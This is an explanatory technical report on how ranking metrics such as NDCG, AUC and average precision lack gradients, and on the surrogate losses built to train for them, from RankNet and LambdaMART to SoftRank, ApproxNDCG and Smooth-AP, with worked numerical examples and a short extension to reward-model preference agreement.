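# Turning evaluation metrics into differentiable losses, and how the loss and the metric come apart

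## Why ranking metrics give no gradient

Ranking models put items in order, such as web pages for a search query or products for a shopper. People judge these models by a metric, a number that depends on that order, but usually train them to minimise a different number. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) calls the metric the "target" cost and the number used in training the "optimization" cost. The optimization cost should be easy to minimise and close to the target cost. The paper describes the mismatch between them as especially acute in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, and points to nine quality measures commonly used there, all of which depend only on the documents' sorted order and relevance labels.

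The differentiable loss that replaces a metric is usually called a surrogate loss. Ranking metrics need one because of a property of sorting, which a list of four items is enough to show.

### Scores, ranks and four metrics

A ranking model gives each item a real-valued score. The items are sorted from highest score to lowest, and an item's rank is its position in that list, counting from 1. For example, human judges might grade the relevance of four search results, A, B, C and D, as 3, 0, 1 and 0, while the model scores them 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The model's ranking is then B, A, C, D, which puts an irrelevant result above the most relevant one.

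Three of the four metrics below need only a yes-or-no label, so A and C count as positive (relevant) and B and D as negative. Accuracy is the share of items on the correct side of a threshold:

Accuracy = (correctly classified items) / (all items)

With the threshold at 0.45 the model is right about A and D and wrong about B and C, so accuracy is 0.50. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one. With n⁺ positives and n⁻ negatives,

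AUC = (positive–negative pairs in which the positive scores higher) / (n⁺ × n⁻)

This example has four such pairs. A and C both score above D and below B, so two of the four pairs are in the right order and AUC is 2/4, or 0.50. The usual convention is to count a tied pair as half.

Average precision (AP) looks at each relevant item in turn and asks what share of the list down to that point is relevant:

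AP = (1 / n⁺) × Σ (relevant items at rank r or above) / r, summed over the ranks r of the relevant items

A is at rank 2, and one of the top two items is relevant, so precision there is 1/2. C is at rank 3, where two of the top three are relevant, giving 2/3. AP is the mean of these two precisions, or 0.583.

NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, uses the full grades. In the version that Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, gives, an item of relevance rel has a gain of 2^rel − 1, and a logarithm of its rank discounts that gain:

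DCG = Σ (2^rel − 1) / log₂(1 + rank)

NDCG = DCG / (the largest DCG that any ordering of the same items could reach)

A's gain is 7 and C's is 1, so the DCG is 7/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 = 4.917. Dividing this by 7.631, the DCG of the best ordering, gives an NDCG of 0.644. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect NDCG because it cancels in the division. Search engineers often cut the sum off at some rank, such as 10, and write NDCG@10.

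Metrics can disagree sharply about the same list. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, mention the extreme case of a single relevant item ranked second, with a great many irrelevant ones. With 1,000 irrelevant items, AUC is 0.999, while AP is 0.5 and NDCG is 0.631. A high value also doesn't necessarily indicate a good ranking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, proved that NDCG with the logarithmic discount tends to 1 for every ranking function as the number of items grows. They also proved that on large datasets it still reliably identifies the better of two substantially different rankers, so it remains useful for comparison.

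### What happens when one score changes

Suppose training raises A's score and leaves the other three alone.

| A's score | Ranking | Accuracy | AUC | AP | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | B, A, C, D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.644 |
| 0.79 | B, A, C, D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.644 |
| 0.81 | A, B, C, D | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.833 | 0.983 |

Raising A's score by 0.29 changes none of the metrics, but raising it by a further 0.02 improves three of them. Over the whole range of A's possible scores, NDCG takes only four values, 0.478, 0.541, 0.644 and 0.983. It changes only when A's score passes that of another item, at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Accuracy changes when a score crosses the threshold, so moving C from 0.40 to 0.46 would raise accuracy to 0.75 without changing the ranking.

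That staircase defeats gradient descent, the procedure behind the training of nearly all neural networks. A network has weights, adjustable numbers that determine its output. For each weight w, gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss L, which is the rate at which L changes as w changes slightly, and then takes a small step in the direction that lowers L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step; Burges typically used values between 0.001 and 0.00001. The weights of a ranking model affect the loss only through the scores sᵢ, so the chain rule of calculus splits the derivative in two:

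∂L/∂w = Σᵢ (∂L/∂sᵢ) · (∂sᵢ/∂w)

The second factor causes no problem, since a network's scores vary smoothly with its weights. But if L is one minus the NDCG, the first factor is zero for every item except at an exact tie, where it is undefined. Every weight therefore receives an update of zero, however bad the ranking is. Grosse makes the same argument about accuracy in the lecture notes *Training a Classifier*. A small enough change in a weight alters no prediction unless an example lies on the decision boundary, where the error rate jumps.

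Writing rank as a count shows where the trouble enters the formulas. An item's rank is one plus the number of items that score higher:

rank(i) = 1 + Σ H(sⱼ − sᵢ), summed over the other items j

H is the Heaviside step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. *Smooth-AP* (2020) and *Robust and Decomposable Average Precision for Image Retrieval* (2021), both on training image search systems, trace AP's missing gradient to H. AUC is an average of such steps, and AP and NDCG are computed from ranks, so all three are also flat between jumps. Much of the later work on smoothing replaces H with a smoother function.

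Each query has its steps in different places, so averaging over more queries makes the metric smoother. In *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*, Yue and Burges (2007) varied the weights of a trained network one at a time and plotted the mean NDCG over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 artificial queries. The curves became smoother with more queries, but even the average over 10,000 had many small local peaks. They then estimated gradients numerically, by shifting all the weights in a random direction and in the opposite direction and comparing the NDCG. On real web search data, a linear model trained this way reached a test NDCG@10 of 0.677, compared with 0.707 for LambdaRank, which supplies hand-designed gradients after each sort. Yue and Burges expected larger datasets to eventually make the numerical approach workable.

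The flatness of ranking metrics also causes trouble for early stopping. Engineers commonly stop training when a metric on validation data stops improving. Hines and Hines (2026), in *ScoreStop*, point out that if that metric is NDCG, training may stop while the underlying loss is still falling, because the scores are moving in a useful direction but have not yet changed the ranking.

### Preference agreement is also a count

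The same structure reappears in language model training under different names. Developers show raters two responses to a prompt and record which one they prefer. They use many such pairs to train a reward model, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as a scoring function derived from human judgments. The model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers then use these rewards to train the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, so that responses with a high reward become more probable.

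The standard metric for a reward model is preference agreement, the share of response pairs that it orders as the raters did. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, write it as

Preference agreement = (1/N) × Σ 1[R(x, y⁺) > R(x, y⁻)]

where R is the reward, x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, and the bracket is worth 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Burges and colleagues had listed the same quantity in 2006 as "pair-wise correct" and noted that it equals AUC when the labels are binary. If A, B, C and D were four responses to one prompt, their grades would yield five pairs with a clear preference. The model orders three of them correctly, for an agreement of 0.60. Raising A's score to 0.79 leaves that at 0.60, and 0.81 makes it 0.80.

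Zhou and Li also measured how often a reward model ranks the right response first among four, a test it fails if it gets any of the three comparisons wrong. Across the 24 reward models they tested on prompts with differing stylistic demands, the best results were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking the top response. Both metrics count correct orderings, so neither has a usable gradient.

### What a surrogate loss changes

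A surrogate loss is a differentiable function that training minimises in place of the metric. A common choice for pairs appears beside the metric in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), with both written in terms of the margin m, the preferred item's score minus the other's. The metric counts the pairs with m > 0. The loss adds up

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

over all pairs. This loss falls steadily as m grows, so it has a slope everywhere. Apply it to the misordered pair of A and B. At A's original score m is −0.30 and the loss is 0.854. At 0.79 the loss has dropped to 0.698, although the pair is still in the wrong order. Crossing to 0.81 puts the pair right and lowers the loss only to 0.688. Nearly all of the improvement in the loss came before the metric moved, and the step that mattered for the metric barely registered in the loss.

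The loss and the metric also respond differently to changes in the scores. Wang and colleagues observe that NDCG is identical for any two scoring functions that put items in the same order, so doubling every score has no effect on it. Doubling does change the pairwise loss, and once every pair is in the correct order, it lowers the loss without improving the ranking. Adding a constant to every score changes neither, since both depend only on differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

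Some surrogates come with a partial guarantee. Grosse gives the example of the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is never smaller than the error count because each pair in the wrong order adds at least 1 to the loss. If the hinge loss is close to zero, the error count must be too. The guarantee is weak when the loss stays large, as it does on noisy data, because a large upper bound is compatible with many error counts.

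### Five gaps between the loss and the goal

A model can do well on its surrogate and still disappoint, and the remedy depends on where the shortfall arises.

Replacing a step with a slope changes the function's value. The smoothing gap is the difference between the surrogate's value and the metric's for the same scores. Suppose AUC's step becomes σ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how gradual the slope is. With A at 0.79, the true AUC is 0.50. The smoothed version gives 0.611 at τ = 0.1, 0.567 at τ = 0.01 and 0.500 at τ = 0.001. *SmoothI* (2021) requires this kind of convergence from a differentiable approximation, whose value must approach the metric's for any set of scores as its sharpness setting grows.

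The statistical gap is the shortfall in the metric that remains even when training minimises the surrogate perfectly on unlimited data. Predicting each document's relevance grade by regression, which Yue and Burges describe as perhaps the most straightforward approach to ranking, can leave such a gap. Suppose item E always has relevance 1, while item F has relevance 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases. Regression with squared error learns the averages, 1 for E and 1.5 for F, and so ranks F first. That order has an expected NDCG of 0.815, whereas ranking E first would give 0.855. More data cannot help, because the regression is already exact. A surrogate with no statistical gap is called consistent. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, stresses that the classical form of this property holds only in the limit and assumes that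 the model can represent any function, which no real network can.

Training may also fail to reach the surrogate's minimum, a shortfall called the optimisation gap. Grosse's example is a classifier that uses squared error on a predicted probability. For a positive item, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is about −0.0066 when the model predicts 0.0067, but −0.125 when it predicts 0.5, so the larger error gets a much smaller correction. Lowering the temperature τ of the smoothed AUC narrows the smoothing gap, but it can also bring back the original problem of having no usable gradient. With A's score back at 0.5, the slope with respect to that score is 0.157 at τ = 0.1, but around 10⁻¹²⁸ at τ = 0.001, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

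The generalisation gap is the difference between the metric on training data and on new data from the same source. A network that memorised its training queries might have an AUC of 1.00 on those and 0.80 on new ones, a gap of 0.20. Some of the literature uses "statistical" differently from this report. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's error into approximation, statistical and optimisation error. Its "statistical error" is the effect of a finite sample, which belongs to the generalisation gap. Its approximation error, the shortfall of the best network of a given size, falls within the statistical gap when the model class is too small to contain the best scorer. Treating imperfect optimisation as a separate source of error goes back at least to Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, which argued that computation changes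 the trade-offs qualitatively once datasets are large.

The validity gap is the difference between a high score on a metric and the quality the metric was meant to measure. Neither better smoothing nor more data of the same kind can close it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong. A reward model that reproduced all of those judgments would have 100% preference agreement and would score the confident wrong answer higher.

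## Pairwise ranking losses, 1999–2010

The first surrogates that ranking researchers widely adopted are smooth versions of the number of pairs in the wrong order. For each query, training applies a loss to the margin m of every pair of items with different relevance grades, where m is the more relevant item's score minus the less relevant item's. In the four-item example, two of the five pairs are in the wrong order because the irrelevant B scores above both A and C. Researchers also use these losses to train for AUC.

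### The hinge and logistic forms

Chapelle and Chang (2011), in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, write the two best-known pairwise losses side by side. RankSVM, which Ralf Herbrich and colleagues developed around 1999 and Thorsten Joachims took up for search engines in 2002, uses the hinge loss. RankNet, which Burges and others published in 2005, uses the logistic loss:

RankSVM: max(0, 1 − m)

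RankNet: log(1 + e^(−m)), which equals −log σ(m)

For the misordered pair (A, B), the hinge loss is 1.30 and the logistic loss is 0.854. For (C, D), which is in the right order with a margin of 0.3, the losses are 0.70 and 0.554. The hinge loss has a constant slope until the margin reaches 1 and is zero after that, so well-separated pairs stop affecting training. The logistic loss never reaches zero.

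RankNet's loss comes from a probability. The model's scores for items i and j, where i is the more relevant, give the probability that i belongs above j:

P = σ(m), with m = sᵢ − sⱼ

Burges also includes a parameter for the steepness of this curve, set to 1 here. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log P when the correct order is certain, and differentiating it gives

∂C/∂sᵢ = −1 / (1 + e^m) and ∂C/∂sⱼ = +1 / (1 + e^m)

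Gradient descent pushes i's score up and j's down by equal amounts. The size of the push is 1 − P, the probability that the model gives to the wrong order, which is 0.574 for (A, B) and 0.426 for (C, D). A tied pair gets a push of 0.5, so its scores still separate. The push on a badly misordered pair approaches 1.

RankNet needs only preference pairs, not relevance grades. The pairs can be inconsistent, as when a judge prefers page A to page B, B to C, and C to A.

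The early version of RankNet updated the network after every pair, which was slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents. Burges and colleagues sped up training by first adding up the adjustments to each document's score from all its pairs, then passing only the totals, which they called λ (lambda), back through the network. On 1,000 web queries, this made training 5.1 times faster for a one-layer network and 8.0 times faster for a two-layer one. It also meant that training a ranker required only one number per document, giving the direction and size of the change to its score.

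### Fewer misordered pairs, worse NDCG

Burges illustrates the weakness of counting pairs with a schematic list of search results. At first a relevant page is at the top and 13 pairs are in the wrong order. Moving that page down three places and the lowest relevant page up five reduces the errors to 11, even though the first three results are now irrelevant. These counts fit a list whose two relevant pages start at ranks 1 and 15 and finish at ranks 4 and 10. For that list, NDCG falls from 0.766 to 0.441.

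The number of misordered pairs can fall while NDCG gets worse, because the pair count ignores position. An irrelevant page above a relevant one counts as one error anywhere in the list, so moving one relevant page up five places far down the list outweighs moving another down three places from the top. Under NDCG's discount, moving from rank 15 to rank 10 raises a page's weight only from 0.250 to 0.289, while moving from rank 1 to rank 4 cuts it from 1 to 0.431.

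Burges and colleagues had given a more extreme case in 2006. Suppose the only two relevant documents are first and last in a list of 1,000, and training moves them to ranks 2 and 3. The number of misordered pairs falls from 998 to 2, but the top result is now irrelevant, so a metric that checks only the top result drops from 1 to 0. NDCG, however, rises slightly, from 0.675 to 0.693. They were also concerned that a model has limited capacity, and would rather use a little of it to move a document from second place to first than a lot of it to move another up from the bottom.

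### LambdaRank

LambdaRank keeps RankNet's push for each pair and scales it by how much the pair matters to the metric. For one query, the procedure is:

1. Score every item and sort the items by score.
2. For each pair with different grades, compute the RankNet push, 1 / (1 + e^m).
3. Work out how much NDCG would change if the two items swapped places and all others stayed where they were. Multiply the push by the size of this change, |ΔNDCG|.
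4. Add the result to the better item's λ and subtract it from the worse item's.
5. Pass the totals back through the network to update its weights, then go on to the next query.

Only the two swapped items contribute to the change in NDCG, so it has a short formula:

|ΔNDCG| = |gainᵢ − gainⱼ| × |1/log₂(1 + rankᵢ) − 1/log₂(1 + rankⱼ)| / (largest possible DCG)

In the four-item example, A has a gain of 7 at rank 2 and B has a gain of 0 at rank 1. The weight for (A, B) is therefore 7 × (1 − 0.631) / 7.631 = 0.339. C has a gain of 1 at rank 3 and D has a gain of 0 at rank 4, so the weight for (C, D) is 1 × (0.500 − 0.431) / 7.631 = 0.009. RankNet's pushes on the two pairs are of similar size, 0.574 and 0.426. After weighting, they are 0.194 and 0.004, a ratio of about 50 to 1.

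Adding up all five pairs gives the total push on each item, with positive numbers meaning up the list:

| Item | Grade | Rank | RankNet | LambdaRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | −1.173 | −0.234 |
| A | 3 | 2 | +1.451 | +0.317 |
| C | 1 | 3 | +0.549 | −0.006 |
| D | 0 | 4 | −0.827 | −0.078 |

RankNet pushes D down quite hard, although D is already last, and pushes C up. LambdaRank barely pushes C at all, which makes sense because C would have to pass A before it could pass B, and passing A would lower NDCG.

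Burges and colleagues chose LambdaRank's weighting rule by trying ten and keeping the one that did best on web search validation data. Some of the ten were modelled on springs, and some estimated the NDCG gradient numerically. The researchers compared LambdaRank with a strong version of RankNet, choosing the RankNet network with the highest validation NDCG. LambdaRank was clearly better on artificial data. On web search data, a linear LambdaRank model roughly matched a two-layer RankNet in NDCG over the longer result lists. On a small intranet dataset with 400 queries, LambdaRank's advantage was not statistically significant.

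### LambdaMART and the Yahoo challenge

LambdaMART applies the same pushes to boosted regression trees. A regression tree uses thresholds on features to divide items into groups, called leaves, and gives every item in a leaf the same output. Boosting builds a model as a sum of such trees, adding one at a time. In each round, LambdaMART sorts each query's items by their current scores, computes the λs and fits a new tree to them by least squares. It then takes a Newton step, setting each leaf's output to the sum of the λs in that leaf divided by the sum of the matching second derivatives, and adds the tree to the model, scaled by the learning rate. Trees lack the smoothly adjustable weights of a neural network, but boosting needs only the derivative with respect to the scores, which the λs supply.

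Burges also notes that LambdaRank updates all of its weights after each query, while each LambdaMART tree is built using all the queries together. A tree can therefore make the ranking worse for some queries if the total improves.

In spring 2010 Yahoo released data from its search engine for a public competition. In the main track, 363 teams submitted rankings. The organisers judged them by expected reciprocal rank (ERR), the average of 1/rank for the first result that satisfies a simulated user reading from the top. A Microsoft team led by Burges won with a combination of 12 models: eight LambdaMART models, two LambdaRank networks and two logistic regressions. Half of the LambdaMART models used changes in ERR as their weights, and half used changes in NDCG.

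The win is only weak evidence that the loss made a difference. The winning ERR was 0.46861 against 0.46786 for the runner-up, a difference that Chapelle and Chang found was not statistically significant (p = 0.262). Their own baseline, a single boosted-tree model that predicted relevance by regression, reached 0.46201. A linear RankSVM reached only 0.43680, but it used a much simpler model as well as a different loss. Chapelle and Chang concluded that the choice of loss matters most when the model is too simple to fit the data, and is secondary with large ensembles of trees.

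### A gradient without a known loss

Normally one writes down a loss and differentiates it. LambdaRank starts from the derivatives, and not every set of derivatives belongs to a function. Burges gives a small example: no function F(x, y) has slope 1 in the x direction and slope x in the y direction. For the λs to be the gradient of some loss, the effect of item j's score on item i's push must equal the effect of i's score on j's push, for every pair:

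∂λᵢ/∂sⱼ = ∂λⱼ/∂sᵢ

This condition holds as long as the order of the items stays the same, and the loss is then RankNet's with each pair's term multiplied by |ΔNDCG|. But the weights change abruptly when two items swap places. When A's score passes B's, the weight on the pair (A, C) jumps from 0.103 to 0.393, even though C's score and rank stay the same. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) describes LambdaMART's targets as heuristic and treats the existence of a matching loss as an assumption.

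Because LambdaRank had no loss to analyse, researchers tested whether training reached a peak of NDCG itself. Yue and Burges varied the weights of LambdaRank-trained networks one at a time and found that each weight's trained value was very close to the one that gave the highest NDCG. In *On the Local Optimality of LambdaRank* (2009), Donmez, Svore and Burges extended LambdaRank to four metrics by replacing the change in NDCG with the change in the chosen metric.

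Changing one weight at a time can miss an improvement that requires changing several weights together. The later test, as Burges describes it, therefore moves all the weights slightly in a random direction and checks whether the metric falls. If it falls in all of 459 random directions, we can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions improve the metric. This is good evidence of a local maximum at a scale where the metric looks smooth. It doesn't rule out a higher maximum elsewhere, and it applies only to the trained networks tested, on their training queries.

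In *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a loss underlying LambdaRank. They treated the ranking as a hidden variable and LambdaRank as a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden variables and fitting the model. In LambdaRank, the first step sorts the items by their current scores, and the second reduces the weighted pairwise loss with that order held fixed.

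They also proved that this loss, with base-2 logarithms and an added constant, is an upper bound on the "NDCG cost", which is a fixed number for each query minus the query's NDCG. The bound applies to the scores that produced the current order, but the weights and the constant change at the next sort, so a lower loss in one round doesn't guarantee a higher NDCG. In the four-item example, moving A from just below B to just above it lowers the NDCG cost from 0.404 to 0.066 but raises the bound from 0.632 to 1.029.

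This also weakens the argument that training must converge. Wang, Li and colleagues cite the general result that expectation–maximisation reaches a local minimum, but that result holds only if no round increases the loss, and here re-sorting can increase it. Their direct evidence is that NDCG levelled off in experiments as they added up to 1,000 trees.

LambdaRank's bound is also loose, and Wang, Li and colleagues derived a tighter one. On one large web search dataset, using the LightGBM library, the tighter loss scored an NDCG@5 of 0.501 on new queries, against 0.507 for LambdaMART. The main problem was the generalisation gap. With the settings tuned for LambdaMART, the tighter loss reached 0.987 on the training data, against 0.642 for LambdaMART. A mixture of the two losses did best on new queries, at 0.512.

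Later work found other weaknesses. Jagerman, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Top-𝐾 Metrics for Neural Ranking Models*, judged that LambdaLoss's original treatment of NDCG cut off at a given rank was an unsound heuristic, and derived replacements. Marcuzzi, Lucchese and Orlando (2023), in *LambdaRank Gradients are Incoherent*, showed that LambdaRank can push a highly relevant document up the ranking less strongly than a less relevant one, and that this goes beyond what one would expect from an approximation. Reducing such cases produced statistically significant gains in NDCG.

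### LambdaMART in current software

LambdaMART is still a standard choice for ranking with tabular features. In XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, it has been the default ranking method since version 2.0, with NDCG as the metric. Version 1.7 used the plain RankNet loss, which is still available. *Which Tricks Are Important for Learning to Rank?* (Lyzhin, Ustimenko and colleagues, 2022) describes LightGBM's implementation of LambdaMART as stronger than other open-source versions. In the paper's tests, however, a related method with smoothed weights usually did better.

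Engineers continue to adapt LambdaMART. *LURE-RAG* (2026) uses it to reorder retrieved documents before a language model answers from them. *LambdaRankIC* (2026) derives the swap weight for Rank IC, a correlation between predicted and actual rankings that financial forecasters use, because the standard implementations don't support that metric.

Although metric weighting is a default, XGBoost's documentation page *Learning to Rank* describes its value as "still up for debate". The page recommends matching the training objective to the target metric when data is plentiful, and using either the NDCG version or plain RankNet when it is scarce. Part of the reason is that some metrics leave few pairs to learn from. Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the first relevant result, so a pair has a non-zero weight only if it includes an irrelevant document ranked above that result.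 XGBoost doesn't offer an objective for this metric.

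## Smoothed NDCG and average precision, from 2008

LambdaRank uses NDCG in training only to weight each pair. In 2008, two groups at Microsoft tried smoothing the metric itself instead. They kept NDCG's formula but replaced each item's rank with a differentiable substitute. This gives an explicit loss, so one can measure directly how far smoothing moves its value from NDCG.

### SoftRank

*SoftRank* (Taylor, Guiver and colleagues, 2008) derives its loss by treating each item's score as a random draw from a bell curve centred on the model's output. Each item then has some probability of landing at each rank, and these probabilities change smoothly as the model's outputs change.

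Drawing scores and sorting them would bring the steps back. The method avoids sorting by working out ranks from two-way contests, as Taylor, Robertson and colleagues explain in the patent *Optimization of Discontinuous Rank Metrics* (2011):

1. For each pair, find the probability that item j outscores item i. If every bell curve has standard deviation ν, this is Φ((sⱼ − sᵢ) / (ν√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
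2. Start with item i alone, in first place. Add the other items one at a time. Each newcomer moves i down one place with the probability from step 1, and otherwise leaves it where it is.
3. Average NDCG's discount over the resulting rank probabilities, and use that average in the NDCG formula.

In the four-item example with ν = 0.1, the probability of outscoring A is 0.983 for B, 0.240 for C and 0.002 for D. A therefore comes first 1.3% of the time, second 75.0%, third 23.7% and last 0.1%. Doing the same for C gives a smoothed NDCG of 0.624, against a true value of 0.644.

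Step 2 treats the contests as independent, although all of A's contests share one draw of A's score, and this can badly distort the probabilities. Four tied items should each have a 25% chance of every rank, but independent contests give each item 12.5% for first place, 37.5% each for second and third, and 12.5% for last. The four chances of coming first add up to 50% instead of 100%. The patent describes a variant that rescales the table of probabilities so that every row and column sums to one. The method is also slow on long lists. Each item has a contest with every other item, and each contest updates a whole set of rank probabilities, so the work grows with the cube of the list's length.

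### ApproxNDCG

Qin, Liu and Li (2008), in *A General Approximation Framework for Direct Optimization of Information Retrieval Measures*, took a shorter route, which reached a journal in 2010. They started from the formula that counts the items scoring higher, and replaced each step in it with a sigmoid:

soft rank(i) = 1 + Σ σ((sⱼ − sᵢ) / τ), summed over the other items j

An item that scores far above i adds almost 1 to i's soft rank, an item far below adds almost nothing, and a tied item adds 0.5. The soft ranks then go into the usual NDCG formula. The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as SoftRank's Φ, so a soft rank is close to SoftRank's average rank. But SoftRank averages the discount over many possible ranks, while ApproxNDCG applies it once, to a single fractional rank. The amount of computation grows only with the square of the list's length.

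At τ = 0.1, B adds 0.953 to A's soft rank, C adds 0.269 and D adds 0.018, bringing it to 2.24. The table shows the results at other temperatures. Its last two columns show how fast A's soft rank improves as A's score rises, counting only B's contribution in one column and only C's in the other.

| τ | Soft rank of A | Smoothed NDCG | Slope from B | Slope from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 0.585 | 0.244 | 0.249 |
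| 0.1 | 2.24 | 0.610 | 0.452 | 1.966 |
| 0.01 | 2.00005 | 0.644 | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0045 |
| True metric | 2 | 0.644 | 0 | 0 |

Qin and colleagues proved that the error in an item's soft rank is below (n − 1) / (1 + e^(δ/τ)), where n is the number of items and δ is the gap between that item's score and the nearest other score. The error in NDCG is at most about 0.72 times the largest rank error. For A, the bound on the rank error is 0.81 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00014 at τ = 0.01. On a web search dataset, their smoothed AP stayed within 0.05 of the true value throughout training for τ between 0.01 and 0.1.

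### Closeness against a usable gradient

At τ = 0.01 the smoothed NDCG matches the true one to three decimal places, but it is nearly useless for fixing this list, because the exponential that makes the approximation accurate also shrinks the gradient. The error that matters is that B ranks above A, and the slope from that pair is about 10⁻¹¹. Almost all of A's remaining gradient comes from C, which is already below A. C contributes nearly 500 million times more than B because C's score is closer to A's.

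At τ = 1 the gradient is ample, but the surrogate barely distinguishes the items, whose soft ranks run only from 2.16 for B to 2.84 for D. As τ grows further, all four approach 2.5. Between these extremes, the slope for a pair with score gap g is largest when τ is about 0.65g, or about 0.19 for A and B. A list contains many different gaps, so no single temperature suits all of its pairs.

A sigmoid flattens out on both sides, so the gradient of a smoothed metric shrinks towards zero on the worst errors, whereas RankNet's gradient grows with the error. The shrinking gradient keeps the model from using capacity on pairs it can't order correctly, but a model that starts with many large errors may never correct them.

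An older experiment on image classification shows how abruptly training can fail when the temperature is too low. Berrada, Zisserman and Kumar (2018), in *Smooth Loss Functions for Deep Top-k Classification*, trained networks to include the right category among five guesses from 100 categories. Their starting loss penalizes the network unless the right category outscores the fifth-highest of the others by a margin. Unlike NDCG, this loss has a slope before smoothing, but for at most two of the 100 scores at a time, and smoothing spreads the slope over more scores.

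Without smoothing, accuracy on the training images was 10.0%, where guessing would give 5%. It was 17.4% at τ = 0.001, then jumped to 99.0% at τ = 0.01 and stayed above 99% up to τ = 100. Accuracy on new images peaked at 91.7% at τ = 0.1 and was still 90.5% at τ = 100. Setting the temperature too low therefore reduced accuracy far more than setting it too high. The loss at τ = 0.001 is mathematically smooth, but most of its derivatives were zero in the computer's arithmetic. The learning rate was the same at every temperature, so a poorly matched rate may explain part of the drop at low temperatures.

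Berrada and colleagues tried to get both benefits by starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training. They gave this up because the learning rate and other settings had to change along with the temperature, and a well-chosen fixed value did just as well. They recommend a low fixed temperature at which the network can still learn its training data.

### Models can change their own smoothing

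The soft rank depends only on score differences divided by τ, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten. If the scores in the example become 5, 8, 4 and 1, the smoothed NDCG at τ = 0.1 rises from 0.610 to 0.644, although the ranking hasn't changed. A network can produce this increase by enlarging the weights in its last layer.

The effective temperature can change during training even if the engineer keeps the temperature setting constant. If the scores spread out, the effective temperature falls, and the gradient on the remaining misordered pairs may vanish before training has corrected them.

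On a bad list, the loss instead favours scores that are closer together. If A fell to last place, the true NDCG would be 0.478. Shrinking all the scores towards each other would bring every soft rank close to 2.5 and the smoothed NDCG close to 0.580, so the model can improve its loss without moving A up.

Scaling also weakens a guarantee from Qin and colleagues. They show that, with unlimited data, training on the surrogate leads to the best achievable metric if the surrogate is close to the metric for every model under consideration. At a fixed τ, this condition fails if the model can shrink its scores freely, because the surrogate stays far from the metric when scores are nearly tied. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the surrogate's best value, and the vanishing gradient makes that value harder to find.

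### Smooth-AP and image retrieval

Image retrieval systems largely avoid the scaling problem because their scores are cosines. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a candidate image's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the query's. Cosines lie between −1 and 1 whatever the length of the embeddings, so larger weights can't inflate the scores beyond that range, though the network can still spread images out within it.

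*Smooth-AP* applied the sigmoid method to these scores in 2020. AP has a convenient form for this purpose:

AP = (1 / n⁺) × Σ (i's rank among the relevant items) / (i's rank among all items), summed over the relevant items i

The loss replaces both ranks with soft ranks. In the four-item example at τ = 0.1, A contributes 1.27/2.24 and C contributes 1.73/2.76, so the smoothed AP is 0.597, compared with a true value of 0.583. The smoothed NDCG was too low for the same scores, so smoothing can overestimate or underestimate a metric. Qin and colleagues had also smoothed AP, but they compared the soft ranks with each other using a second sigmoid with its own temperature.

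In tests on a large collection of faces, mean AP (mAP, the average over queries) was 0.824 at τ = 0.1, 0.844 at τ = 0.01 and 0.839 at τ = 0.001. At τ = 0.01, the best setting, the loss stops pushing a pair apart once the right image scores about 0.1 higher than the wrong one. Further training with Smooth-AP raised the mAP of a strong face recognition network from 0.858 to 0.902. The triplet loss, a hinge loss on pairs of candidates for the same query, reached 0.880.

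### Small batches and whole-collection metrics

Neural networks train on batches, small samples of the data, so the loss compares only the images in each batch. When a loss averages over examples, a random batch gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the loss on the full dataset. A batch doesn't give an unbiased estimate of AP or recall, because an item's rank depends on everything else in the collection.

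Suppose a query has one matching image, and 100 of the 100,000 non-matching images score above it. In the full collection the match is at rank 101, so AP is 0.0099. A batch containing the match and 124 random non-matching images will usually include none of those 100. The average AP over such batches is 0.94, so the model appears to have almost solved the query. With 3,999 non-matching images in the batch, the average is 0.24, which is still far too high but leaves much more error for training to correct.

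Results with *Smooth-AP* fit this explanation. On the same faces, mAP rose from 0.824 with batches of 64 to 0.844 with 128 and 0.853 with 256. At a batch size of 128, using 16 images of each person instead of 4 lowered mAP from 0.844 to 0.824, probably because the batch then contained fewer different people and so fewer convincing lookalikes. On a product search benchmark, increasing the batch size from 224 to 384 raised the share of queries with a correct top result by 0.9 percentage points. At the smaller size, Smooth-AP beat the best earlier AP-based method by only 0.6 points.

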